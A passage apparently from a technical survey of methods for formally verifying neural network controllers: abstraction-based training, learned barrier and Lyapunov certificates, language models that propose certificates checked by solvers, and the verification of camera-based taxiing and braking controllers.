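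The search failed on a platoon of four cars, which has seven variables, stopping after six hours at its limit of ten million boxes. At the box sizes used in training, the start region alone spans ten boxes per variable, or ten million in total, so the search couldn't have covered both the start region and everything reachable from it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* also identifies combinatorial explosion as a practical limit on discrete abstractions in general.

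Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, kept the boxes for the network but tracked the reachable states more precisely. Their tool, BBReach, cuts a set of states along the grid lines, runs the network once for each piece and computes where that piece goes. In the mountain car example, it would keep the strip from 0.2 to 0.22 instead of the whole box from 0.2 to 0.4. To limit the number of pieces, it merges neighbouring ones, which adds a little error.

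BBReach proved that controllers reach a goal without entering an unsafe region in all 28 of its test cases, which had two to six variables. Polar, which bounds the outputs of ordinary networks, succeeded in 24 with its own controllers. On an adaptive cruise control problem, BBReach took about 15 seconds even with a larger network, while Polar's time rose from 84 to 677 seconds. Polar was sometimes faster with small networks. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the number of reachable sets can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

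Another way to need fewer boxes is to let the action vary within each one. In 2023, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, trained networks that output the coefficients of a linear rule for each box. The rule then computes the action from the exact state. They increased the number of boxes until the controller reached a set reward:

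| System | Variables | Boxes with constant actions | Boxes with linear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B2 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 25^4 (about 390,000) | 16 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 4^12 (about 17 million) | 1 |

Their tool, LinCon, verified the quadrotor for 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while Polar and Verisig 2.0 completed only two steps on ordinary networks within two hours. But the quadrotor used a single box, so its controller is just one set of linear formulas. The task was to climb above a certain height, which evidently doesn't require a neural network. The cart-pole is better evidence for the method because it needed several boxes, and LinCon verified it in 151 seconds.

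### Controllers trained in other ways

None of these guarantees hold for a network trained on exact states. Such a network can choose different actions within one box, so running it once per box can miss some of them. This is why Jin and colleagues could not apply Trainify to the ordinary controllers in their comparison.

One workaround is to extract a second policy from the trained network. Jin, Wang and Zhang extracted one with finitely many possible inputs and found that it performed about as well as the original. As with decision trees that imitate neural policies, the proof covers only the extracted policy.

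### Repairing single boxes

When a proof fails, Trainify retrains the whole network. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) object that this can introduce new failures elsewhere. Their method, ReachECO, keeps the boxes and changes the action only in selected ones.

The box whose action needs to change may come well before the failure. For example, a car about to hit an obstacle may already be going too fast to brake in time. ReachECO first searches for other actions at the point where the proof fails. If none avoids the danger, it goes back one step and searches for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer, and so on. Changes made for different failures can conflict, because two reachable sets in the same box may need different actions, so the method has to find one assignment of actions that satisfies all the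 requirements.

Kresse and colleagues applied this to controllers that are exact logic circuits, so they can change one box without affecting any other. They proved that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model. If the procedure tries every available action, it also finds a repair whenever one exists within the abstraction. Otherwise it returns "unknown". In experiments, ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers for adaptive cruise control, a docking task and a car moving in two dimensions.

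## Abstractions and certificates learned by a second model

Trainify and its successors train a controller on boxes defined by people or by a fixed refinement rule. Researchers have also trained a second model to produce what the proof relies on. This can be a simplified version of the environment or a certificate, which is a function over states whose properties, once checked, imply safety or another guarantee.

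Trained models make mistakes, so these methods formally check what the model produces. A learner fits a candidate abstraction or certificate to a finite set of sample states. A checker, usually an SMT solver, then searches the whole region of interest for a state where the candidate breaks one of the required conditions. If the checker finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and fits a new candidate. If the checker proves that no such state exists, it accepts the candidate. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

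### A proof from one function

A barrier certificate is a function B that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. For systems that move in steps, *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) requires that B is at most 0 in every start state, is above 0 in every unsafe state, and never rises from one step to the next. B therefore stays at or below 0 in every state the system can reach, so none of those states is unsafe.

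Such a function can prove claims that the templates could not, such as safety for all time when the square with coordinates between −1 and 1 rotates by one radian per step. The function B = x₁² + x₂² − 2 is enough. B is at most 0 in the starting square, reaching 0 at the corners, and at least 2 in the unsafe region, where |x₁| ≥ 2. Rotation doesn't change B. Each of these three checks concerns only single states or single steps, but together they prove that the system never reaches the unsafe region.

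The third condition is stricter than safety requires, because it is enough that every step from a state with B ≤ 0 leads to another such state. With this weaker rule, the loop could work as follows for the original cart on the track. The learner proposes B = x − 9, which is negative at both start positions and positive from 10 onwards. The checker returns position 8, because B is −1 there but 1 at the next position, 10. The learner then proposes B = x − 7, and the checker finds no violation. This function is at most 0 exactly at positions 0 to 7, so it divides the positions in the same way as the predicate x ≥ 8.

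The bad proposal, x − 9, added one round. It couldn't have produced a false proof, because nothing depends on a candidate until the checker accepts it. In CEGAR, by contrast, every intermediate abstraction is already sound, and a counterexample is a path that may not exist in the system. A CEGIS counterexample refutes the proposal but is little evidence about the system. The cart, for example, is safe and never visits position 8. So if the loop keeps failing, it remains unknown whether the system is safe. A bug or rounding error in the checker may let it accept a bad proposal, however carefully the learner was trained.

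### A network that stands in for the environment

In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) trained small ReLU networks to replace a system's equations of motion. Their test systems contain no learned controller, so the networks serve as the abstraction rather than as the controller being verified.

Suppose f(x) is the system's true velocity in state x and N(x) is the network's output. The solver must prove that the two differ by at most ε everywhere in a chosen region. (If the original system already has disturbances of size δ, the limit is ε − δ.) The verifier then analyzes a system with velocity N(x) + d, where the disturbance d can have any magnitude up to ε and can change at any moment. The true velocity always equals N(x) plus some permitted disturbance, so every motion of the original system is also a possible motion of this one, and the original is safe if this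 one is.

Suppose the true velocity in a one-dimensional system is x² for x between −1 and 1. A network with two ReLUs can compute |x| − 1/8, which is off by at most 1/8. If the learner's error bound were 0.1, the checker could return the counterexample x = 0, where the true velocity is 0 and the network gives −0.125.

With the correct bound, the abstraction proves that a system starting at −0.5 never passes 0, because to the left of 0 the velocity is at most −x, which shrinks to 0 as x approaches 0. The abstraction is less useful for a system that starts at 0. The real system stays there, but the disturbance can push the abstract system left towards −0.25, so this network can't prove the true claim that x never falls below −0.1. A network with more neurons and a smaller error could prove it.

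A ReLU network is convenient here because it is piecewise linear. Each combination of active and inactive neurons that can occur corresponds to one polyhedron of states, within which the network is linear. Abate and colleagues turned each polyhedron into one mode of a hybrid automaton, a model that follows simple continuous dynamics within a mode and can switch between modes. They passed the automaton to SpaceEx, a tool specialized in such models. Training thus decides where to divide the state space, and it can produce few regions. A network with 28 hidden neurons has about 268 million combinations, but only 12 occurred in the benchmark called "Exponential".

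The next table compares the method with Flow*, an established tool that encloses nonlinear motion with Taylor models.

| System | Flow* | Neural abstraction | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 s | 215 s | 8 |
| Steam governor | 62 s | 219 s | 29 |
| Exponential | Error grew too large | 308 s | 12 |
| Water tank | No result | 49 s | 6 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | No result | 19 s | 12 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | No result | 59 s | 32 |

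Flow* needs the derivatives of the equations, so it has trouble with terms such as a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero. The neural method needs only a certified bound on the error, but Flow* was much faster where it succeeded.

All these proofs cover at most two units of time, and the systems have few variables. Checking the error bound takes the largest share of the running time, and SpaceEx performs poorly when there are many modes. People still choose the size of the network, which involves a trade-off much like choosing the number of predicates. More neurons allow a smaller error but tend to create more modes.

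### Training a controller together with its certificate

With abstractions of this kind, a verifier must still explore the simplified system. Abate's survey of his group's work, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), presents certificates as a way to avoid building a finite graph of abstract states, whose size tends to explode. The hard part is then finding the certificate. Abate uses the term "neural proof" for a proof rule, which sets the conditions a certificate must meet, together with a trained network that meets them.

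He also distinguishes two kinds of certificate for systems with a controller. One shows that a suitable action exists in every state, but that action still has to be found later. The other applies to a particular controller. Only the second shows that a given neural policy is safe, because a policy may not choose a suitable action even when one exists.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, produced certificates of the second kind. Their certificate is a network V that must satisfy three conditions for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

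1. V(x) ≤ β in every start state.
2. From every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, one step of the closed loop lowers V by at least ε.
3. V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state.

The statement V(x) ≤ β acts as a single learned predicate. The states that satisfy it include all start states and no unsafe ones, and the second condition keeps the system among them until it reaches the goal. They therefore form an invariant up to that point, with a boundary that can follow whatever curve the network learns. The second condition also guarantees that the system reaches the goal, because V has a lower limit and can't keep falling by ε forever. A function that steadily decreases in this way is called a Lyapunov function, hence the paper's title.

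To check the second condition, the solver Marabou needs one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, one for its value before the step and one for its value after. These are enough however many steps the controller takes to reach the goal. Bounded model checking would need a copy of the controller for every step, and in the paper's simulations most controllers took at least 50 steps on average.

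The system is a spacecraft that moves in a plane and must dock with another. Its state consists of two positions and two velocities. It has a mass of 12 kilograms, and its thrusters provide up to 1 newton in each direction. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus a small amount that grows with the distance. This limit is nonlinear, so the researchers replaced it with a conservative linear approximation. They also replaced the circular docking area, 1 metre across, with a 0.7-metre square that fits inside it.

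Ordinary training produced controllers that docked easily, but how often they obeyed the safety rule varied widely with network size. In 4,000 simulated runs per network, controllers with two layers of 32 neurons nearly always docked but obeyed the rule only 5 percent of the time. Controllers with 64 neurons per layer obeyed it 100 percent of the time, and those with 200 obeyed it 92 percent of the time. For the proofs, Mandal and colleagues used a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30. The CEGIS loop retrained both networks whenever Marabou found a counterexample, so, as with Trainify, the guarantee covers only the final controller.

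With the three conditions unchanged, the loop succeeded once in 25 attempts of up to 12 hours each. It did better after the researchers set the certificate's value by hand in the goal and in the unsafe region, which makes the third condition true automatically. The loop then succeeded for start positions within 3 metres of the target in each direction, but not within 4 metres.

Larger regions were covered by chaining certificates together. The first controller docks the spacecraft from nearby. Each later controller starts farther out and only has to bring the spacecraft into the region covered by the previous certificate.

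| Start region | Start regions of earlier stages | Fastest total time | Successful runs of the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 m | None | 1.2 h | 5 of 5 |
| ±3 m | None | 1.0 h | 2 of 5 |
| ±3 m | ±2 | 2.4 h | 5 of 5 |
| ±5 m | ±3 | 1.8 h | 5 of 5 |
| ±5 m | ±2, ±3, ±4 | 3.4 h | 5 of 5 |
| ±11 m | ±3, ±5, ±7, ±9 | 5.7 h | 5 of 5 |

These totals count only the fastest of five runs at each stage, so they understate the computation used. People also picked the intermediate regions, and the two rows for ±5 metres show that the choice matters. Mandal and colleagues leave finding a good way to choose them to later work.

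Still, this is a strong result, since no tool in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition verified the full version of its docking task. However, those tools had to verify a given controller and couldn't retrain it.

The guarantee of arrival is weak with the settings used in the experiments, which were β = 1, ε = 10⁻⁷ and a value of −10 at the goal. If V never falls below −10, the conditions allow the system to take up to 110 million steps to reach the goal. A decrease of 10⁻⁷ is also small enough that rounding errors in the solver could matter.

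### Value functions as certificates

When chance is involved, a certificate can require a decrease only on average, because an unlucky step may lead away from the goal. A function whose expected value never rises is called a supermartingale.

Reinforcement learning already produces a function similar to a certificate. The value function V gives the expected total reward from each state under a policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a charging station, where it stays once it arrives, and γ = 0.9. At the station, V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One step away V is 9, and two steps away it is 8.1. The function 10 − V is therefore 1.9 two steps away, 1 one step away and 0 at the station, so it decreases as the robot approaches, as a certificate should.

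*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that value functions can serve as certificates for a very broad class of claims about infinite runs, such as "visit b again and again and never enter h". If a policy satisfies the claim with probability 1, and the expected time to make progress has a fixed upper limit, then a suitable reward makes the value function a valid certificate. The theorem also covers continuous state spaces. Standard training algorithms already estimate value functions, so they could propose certificates with little extra computation.

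A checker can test the certificate conditions directly on any function. If they hold, the guarantee holds regardless of where the function came from, so in practice nobody needs to confirm the theorem's assumptions about the policy.

In a modest first test, Abate and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid in which a move goes sideways one time in three. For each of eight claims, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. The certificates passed for all eight good policies and failed for all eight bad ones, whose true probabilities of success ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. But they calculated the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. A neural network would only approximate these functions, and how its errors would affect the check is an open question.

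The method also needs an invariant that it does not produce itself. On the grid, the researchers obtained one by listing all reachable states, which already shows whether the robot can ever enter h. For a large system, finding the reachable states is the original safety problem.

### Language models that propose certificates

A language model can serve as the learner without being trained on the system. It reads the system's equations and writes a candidate as a formula. Taheri and colleagues tried this on 100 systems with one to eight variables. For 68 of them, the model also had to write the controller. The controllers are short formulas, not neural networks, so the results don't show how well the approach would work on learned policies.

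One of their discrete systems rotates the state by 90 degrees and shrinks it a hundredfold at each step. The start region is the box [0.1, 0.4] × [0.1, 0.55], and the unsafe region is [0.45, 0.5] × [0.6, 1.0]. The model proposed the function x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, which is at most −0.0375 in the start region and at least 0.0625 in the unsafe region. It falls at every step except at the origin, where it stays the same.

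With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. The full framework raised these numbers to 90 and 46. It looked up similar problems it had already solved, tested each candidate on 5,000 sample states before calling a solver, and returned any violations to the model. Claude solved 49 of its 90 systems on the first try.

Some of these problems are easier than they look. One published example has four variables, each with its own unlimited control input, so the controller can simply push them all towards zero. The framework also replaces functions such as sine with polynomial approximations when a solver can't handle them. Unless the proof accounts for the approximation error, it applies to a slightly different system.

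Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *LLM2Cert*. They collected 105 systems, including new ones with more variables and versions with limited controls, and accepted only exact proofs. If the SMT solvers can't settle a condition, a language model tries to prove it in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. The model can write only the proof, not change the statement, and an audit rejects proofs with gaps or extra assumptions.

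In the running example, a system with a cosine term starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the unit circle as the barrier. Solvers confirmed that the controller respects its limits, that the circle encloses the start region and that it excludes the unsafe disc. They timed out on the last condition, that the state always moves inwards from the circle. The language model's first two Lean proofs of this condition failed, one of them because of a wrong lemma name. The third succeeded by showing that a quantity that must be positive is at least 0.3.

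| Method | Systems verified, of 105 |
|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 63 |
| Feedback, SMT solvers only | 57 |
| Feedback, Lean only | 60 |
| Feedback, both | 81 |

Single proposals succeeded 63 times, more than either version with feedback but only one checker, probably because the single-proposal runs could use both checkers. If so, many first proposals were already good certificates, and the bottleneck was proving them. The results for the 81 accepted certificates support this. Given 15 minutes per condition, SMT solvers alone could confirm 59 of them and Lean alone 64. The solvers confirmed all 41 certificates for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40.

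Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier tools, most of which train neural certificates. On the 51 systems that at least one of these tools supports, the tools together verified 19 by their own standards. Those standards sometimes exclude a small area around the origin or tolerate small violations, and only 11 of the proofs met the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51. Most of the full set of 105 systems come from published papers, though, and a language model may have seen their certificates in training. LLM2Cert verified 8 of the 14 newly constructed systems, which is probably a better guide to how it would do on new problems.

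### Language models that write the analysis

A language model can also propose a verifier's abstract transformers, the rules for passing a set of values through each operation in a network. In a zonotope analysis, for example, the transformer for a ReLU encloses it between two parallel lines. Unlike the ready-made analyses that Charon chooses from, a newly written transformer may be unsound.

In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025), a language model writes abstract transformers in a small special-purpose language, and an SMT solver checks whether they are sound. An "unsound" verdict alone gives the model little information for improving a candidate, so the framework also calculates how far the candidate is from being sound. It then returns the best candidate so far to the model with a counterexample.

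One soundness check of an abstract transformer is enough for networks of any size, because the transformer uses only a few neurons at a time. The solver can therefore reason about a small symbolic network that represents every place where the transformer could apply (*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, 2025).

Gu and colleagues demonstrate the loop on HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. According to the paper, the literature contained no DeepPoly transformer for HardSigmoid that was sound for all inputs, so the model couldn't have copied one. Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model, found one. They also report that the generated transformers for common operations match hand-written ones.

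Soundness alone doesn't make a transformer useful. A rule that always returns the interval [0, 1] is sound for HardSigmoid, so the solver would accept it. But the rule discards all the information the analysis had about the input, so every proof that depends on that information would fail.

### Loop invariants for ordinary programs

There is much more evidence for ordinary software, where the equivalent task is to find loop invariants, statements that are true before and after every pass through a loop. With an invariant, a verifier has to check only one pass instead of all of them. These programs contain explicit instructions and no neural controller, so success rates on them don't carry over to learned policies.

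Success rates vary widely. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) reports up to 49 percent with step-by-step instructions and 76 percent with solved examples in the prompt. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) recounts earlier results. GPT-3.5 found correct invariants for 50.5 percent of 106 C programs after 15 attempts with a basic prompt, and for 84.9 percent with invariant patterns, reuse of earlier candidates and feedback from the verifier. Later work that combined reasoning models with SMT solvers solved every problem in a standard set of 133 small programs.

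More complicated proofs can be much harder to generate. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three models wrote specifications and proof annotations for 303 functions, and the verifier accepted 31.4 percent of the results overall and about 12 percent of those for functions with loops.

The choice of model matters at least as much. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) contains 849 proof tasks from real systems software in Rust. The same simple agent completed 17 percent of them with o4-mini, 50 percent with GPT-5, 81 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 94 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. Rates from older models, including those in *BarrierBench*, therefore probably understate what current models can do.

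The verifier rejected the failed attempts, so a low success rate left the remaining programs unverified rather than falsely proved. The risk is greater when the model also writes the specification, as in the VeriFast study when a prompt contained only a natural-language description. The verifier can confirm that a program meets that specification, but not that the specification matches what the user meant.

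### What people still decide

For controllers, people decide what counts as a certificate, and a poor rule can make the search fail. Suppose the cart's certificate has to satisfy the stricter rule from *BarrierBench*, that B never rises at any step. The cart cycles through positions 5, 4 and 6, so B must have the same value at all three. A linear or quadratic function with the same value at three points is constant, so it can't separate safe positions from unsafe ones. Although x − 7 passes under the weaker rule, the loop would reject every linear or quadratic candidate under the stricter one, and no counterexample would show that the rule was the cause.

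People also choose the region in which the conditions must hold. The network |x| − 1/8 has a certified error of at most 1/8 for x between −1 and 1. At x = 2, the true velocity is 4 and the network gives 1.875, an error 17 times the bound. A proof that uses this network does not cover motion outside the region.

People also supply the environment model. The docking proof assumes that orbital motion is approximately linear, that the spacecraft's mass stays at 12 kilograms as it burns fuel, and that the thrusters do exactly what the controller commands. The proof checks the speed limit only at the end of each time step. As with CEGAR, the counterexamples all come from this model, so they can't test these assumptions.

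One alternative is to give up the solver. Abate describes work by Rickard and colleagues that needs no hand-written equations to model the system and calculates a statistical guarantee from the same sampled behaviour that trained the certificate. But the certificate may then fail on behaviour that the samples missed, and the guarantee only limits how likely that is.

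## Controllers that see through a camera

The controller in the docking proof receives the spacecraft's exact position and velocity, but many other controllers receive a camera image. Their safety properties still concern positions, so verifying them requires knowing which images each position can produce.

No formula gives the image a camera will produce from a given position, because the same spot on a runway looks different at noon and at dusk, on wet tarmac or after new skid marks. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method models the wide range of real images a system might encounter. Ordinary robustness queries, which let every pixel change slightly, are a poor substitute because a shadow or a missing stripe changes some pixels a lot. Someone therefore has to choose a model of what the camera sees, and that model becomes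 part of the environment model, which refinement takes as given.

The standard test case is an aircraft taxiing along a runway or taxiway. Its state is its distance from the centre line and its heading error, the angle between its heading and that line. A network estimates both from a camera image, and a simple controller steers the aircraft back towards the centre line. Boeing's experimental network for this task, TaxiNet, takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Much of the research uses a smaller, related network that takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers.

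### A network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz (not the Katz of *Reluplex*), Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a network that produces images. They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

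The generator takes as input the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers called latents. The latents stand for whatever else changes the image, mainly the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is visible. The training data were 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

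Connecting the generator to the small taxiing network gives a single network with four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle. Katz and colleagues first had to train a plain ReLU network to imitate their original generator, whose architecture most verifiers don't support. They then divided the state space into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values, then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next.

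This proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves it. The result was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge pointing outwards, where they probably have no time to turn. For starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of straight ahead, the set of reachable states shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

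Both results assume that every camera image is one the generator can produce for the aircraft's current state. Strictly, this assumption nearly always fails. For any one state, varying the two latents produces a surface of at most two dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, and a real image will usually lie slightly off it. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. They used these distances to help choose between generators, but not in the proof.

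The generator was trained with latents from −1 to 1, but they cut the range to ±0.8 after the first verification results showed that values near the limits often produced images with artefacts. That is reasonable if such images never occur. But they removed images from the environment model after seeing the results, and the proof can't show whether any of those images were realistic.

The assumption can be weakened, because an image off the surface does no harm if the controller's response to it stays within the range computed for that cell. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) applies a related idea by training a camera model to match the controller's responses instead of the pixels. However, that model produces only one image per state, so it leaves out changes in lighting. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric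 Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead describes uncertain views through geometric transformations of the image, which a verifier can bound.

### Latents that stand for physical conditions

A GAN's latents have no fixed physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting the range ±0.8 covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained an image generator whose latents are physical quantities such as the lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. They call this generator a world model. On the taxiing task, a world model with 50,000 parameters reproduced unseen images more accurately than the two earlier generators, which had 232,000 and 2.76 million parameters.

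The verification experiments use a car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The car's speed is known, and its distance from the obstacle is estimated from an image. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and a grid divides these starting conditions into 10,000 cells. The earlier verifier in the table comes from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). The similarity score compares generated images with unseen ones from the driving simulator, and a score of 1 means they are identical.

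| Camera model | Verifier | Similarity | Safe | Unsafe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Earlier | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey images | New | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour images | New | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The new verifier settled every cell for the grey images, using 1,043 GPU-hours. More than half of its safety proofs came from searching backwards from the collisions. For the colour images, it had so far analyzed only 3 of the 1,825 open cells.

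The verifier found a collision in 35 percent of the cells, but most of these collisions result from the car's braking limit rather than its vision. At full braking, the modelled car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. About 32 percent of the starts on the grid leave too little room to brake, whatever the camera shows.

The complete result is for the less faithful camera model, whose images have about the right brightness but lose the structure of the scene. The colour result also required a change to the controller. The original benchmark estimates distance with an attention-based network, which verifiers handle badly, so Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network instead. In about ten GPU-hours, their method verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the original. However, the original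 network had a lower average distance error (0.17 metres against 0.38).

All the images came from simulators. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces, and as of September 2026 they can only measure how similar the images are.

### A limit on the error

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, leave images out of the proof. They replace the camera and the perception network with a rule that the estimate can be anything within a distance r of a centre that depends on the true value. They fit the centre to sample images by linear regression, which captures any systematic bias. They set r to the largest error that the controller can tolerate without breaking a chosen requirement, rather than deriving it from the data.

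Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of the centre line, estimates x as z, and moves z/2 metres to the left. No step may take it farther from the line. At x = 1, any estimate from 0 to 4 is acceptable. If the network typically estimates 10 percent too low, its estimates at x = 1 are centred on 0.9, and r, the allowed deviation from that centre, can be almost 0.9. At x = 0.1, r falls to 0.09, and at x = 0 the estimate has to be perfect. All states in a cell share one value of r, which has to be small enough for every one of them, so the cell from 0.9 to 1.2 metres gets 0.81 and the cell from 0 to 0.3 metres gets zero.

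Hsieh and colleagues applied this to two tasks closely related to taxiing, keeping a car in its lane and driving a farm robot between rows of crops. For the car, they used simulated images of three types of road by day and at dawn, with at least 300 images per cell. They required that a tracking error, which combines the car's position and heading, never grow. A program checker confirmed that the controller's code meets this requirement when the estimates obey the rule.

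The proof assumes that the real network's estimate stays within r of the centre for every image. Hsieh and colleagues tested this on new images. With the finest grid, in several cells more than 90 percent of the estimates were within r, but in others hardly any were, so the assumption is false for much of the state space. The result is best read as a specification of how accurate the network would have to be. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating these percentages as probabilities of safety, since the test images may not be distributed like those on a real road.

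The worst cells included those where the car is well centred. As in the toy example, the requirement allows almost no estimation error there, although a small error in the middle of the lane is harmless. If the toy vehicle only had to stay within 1.2 metres of the line, any estimate between −2.4 and 2.4 would be acceptable at x = 0. Hsieh and colleagues tried two other measures of tracking error, which moved the bad cells but didn't eliminate them. Smaller cells helped, and so did testing on only one type of road.

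### Measured error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, accepted that the network would sometimes be wrong and counted how often. They ran Boeing's full 24-layer TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. They sorted positions into five categories and headings into three, then compared the network's estimates with the true values. The table shows the results for heading.

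| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages and a similar table for position replace the camera and the network. Together with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, they form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A probabilistic model checker then computes how likely the aircraft is to move more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

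An aircraft that is on the centre line and heading straight has about a 1 percent chance of breaking the heading rule within its first two decisions. The controller first turns it right by mistake with probability 0.27, which leaves it right of the line and heading right. The controller then turns it further right, past the 35-degree limit, with probability 0.037. The 1 percent figure is partly due to a crude model of the aircraft, in which one turn changes the heading by a whole category.

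The method needs no access to the network's weights, and the size of the network doesn't matter. An analysis of 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. None of the generative camera models above has been used to verify a network as large as TaxiNet with full-size images.

The result depends on several statistical assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from the distribution the aircraft will meet in use, and that this distribution never changes. To keep the model simple, they also treat errors in position and heading as independent. The model assigns zero probability to errors that never appeared in the data. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but a network with a true error rate of 0.14 percent would also show no such errors about one time in twenty. The team also computed confidence intervals to account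 for the limited number of images, but these also leave out the unseen errors, and computing them took too long beyond four steps.

The Markov chain also treats each new image as an independent draw, which affects the analysis of an added safeguard that checks the network's internal values and rejects images the network is likely to misread. The check accepted 82 percent of the images, and accuracy for heading was 76 percent on those, compared with 70 percent without the check. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. With that limit set at ten, the calculated chance of aborting at any one decision is about 3 in 100 million. But consecutive images look alike, so fog that causes one rejection may well cause ten in a row.

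### Predicates about visible things

The methods so far describe images through the positions that produce them. Predicates can also describe what an image shows, such as "this contains wheels". No one can write such a predicate as a formula over pixels, so *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses a trained model, CLIP, to evaluate it. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of 512 numbers, called embeddings, and is trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings.

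Mangal and colleagues use predicates that compare two concepts. "Wheels > ears" is true of an image if the image's embedding is more similar to captions about wheels than to captions about ears. A typical specification requires wheels > ears to hold whenever a classifier outputs "truck". They derived 522 such comparisons for a classifier with ten classes, using 18 concepts.

Verifying CLIP and the classifier together would take far too much computation. The researchers instead trained a linear map (plus a constant) from the classifier's own 512-number embeddings to CLIP's. An image's similarity to a caption depends on the angle between their embeddings. The length of the image's embedding cancels out when two concepts are compared, so "wheels > ears" becomes a linear inequality over the classifier's embedding, like x + y ≥ 10 but with learned coefficients. Since the classifier's last layer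 is also linear, a solver can check each specification in seconds.

A successful check proves that within a chosen region of embeddings, wherever the last layer outputs "truck", one weighted sum is larger than another. This would show that the image contains wheels only if CLIP's representation of wheels matched a person's concept of them and the map reproduced CLIP's embeddings. Mangal and colleagues note the first condition and tested both statistically. The comparisons held for most test images, except for some concepts such as "text" on trucks, but the map reproduced the embeddings imperfectly.

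One of their examples shows why that matters. The classifier mistook a plane for a ship, while CLIP recognized the plane. But when the researchers passed the classifier's embedding through the map and classified the result by CLIP's method, they also got "ship". The translated embedding kept the classifier's mistake, so a predicate evaluated on it may miss the errors it is meant to catch.

The proofs also covered little. The researchers drew boxes around the embeddings of real images, and most specifications failed somewhere in the larger boxes, often at points that may not correspond to any meaningful image. Smaller boxes had fewer violations, and every specification held in three of them, but each of those three contained only a single point. The experiments concern single decisions by an image classifier, so using such predicates for a taxiing aircraft would still require a model of how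 the aircraft's actions change what the camera shows.

### A change of light, camera or airport

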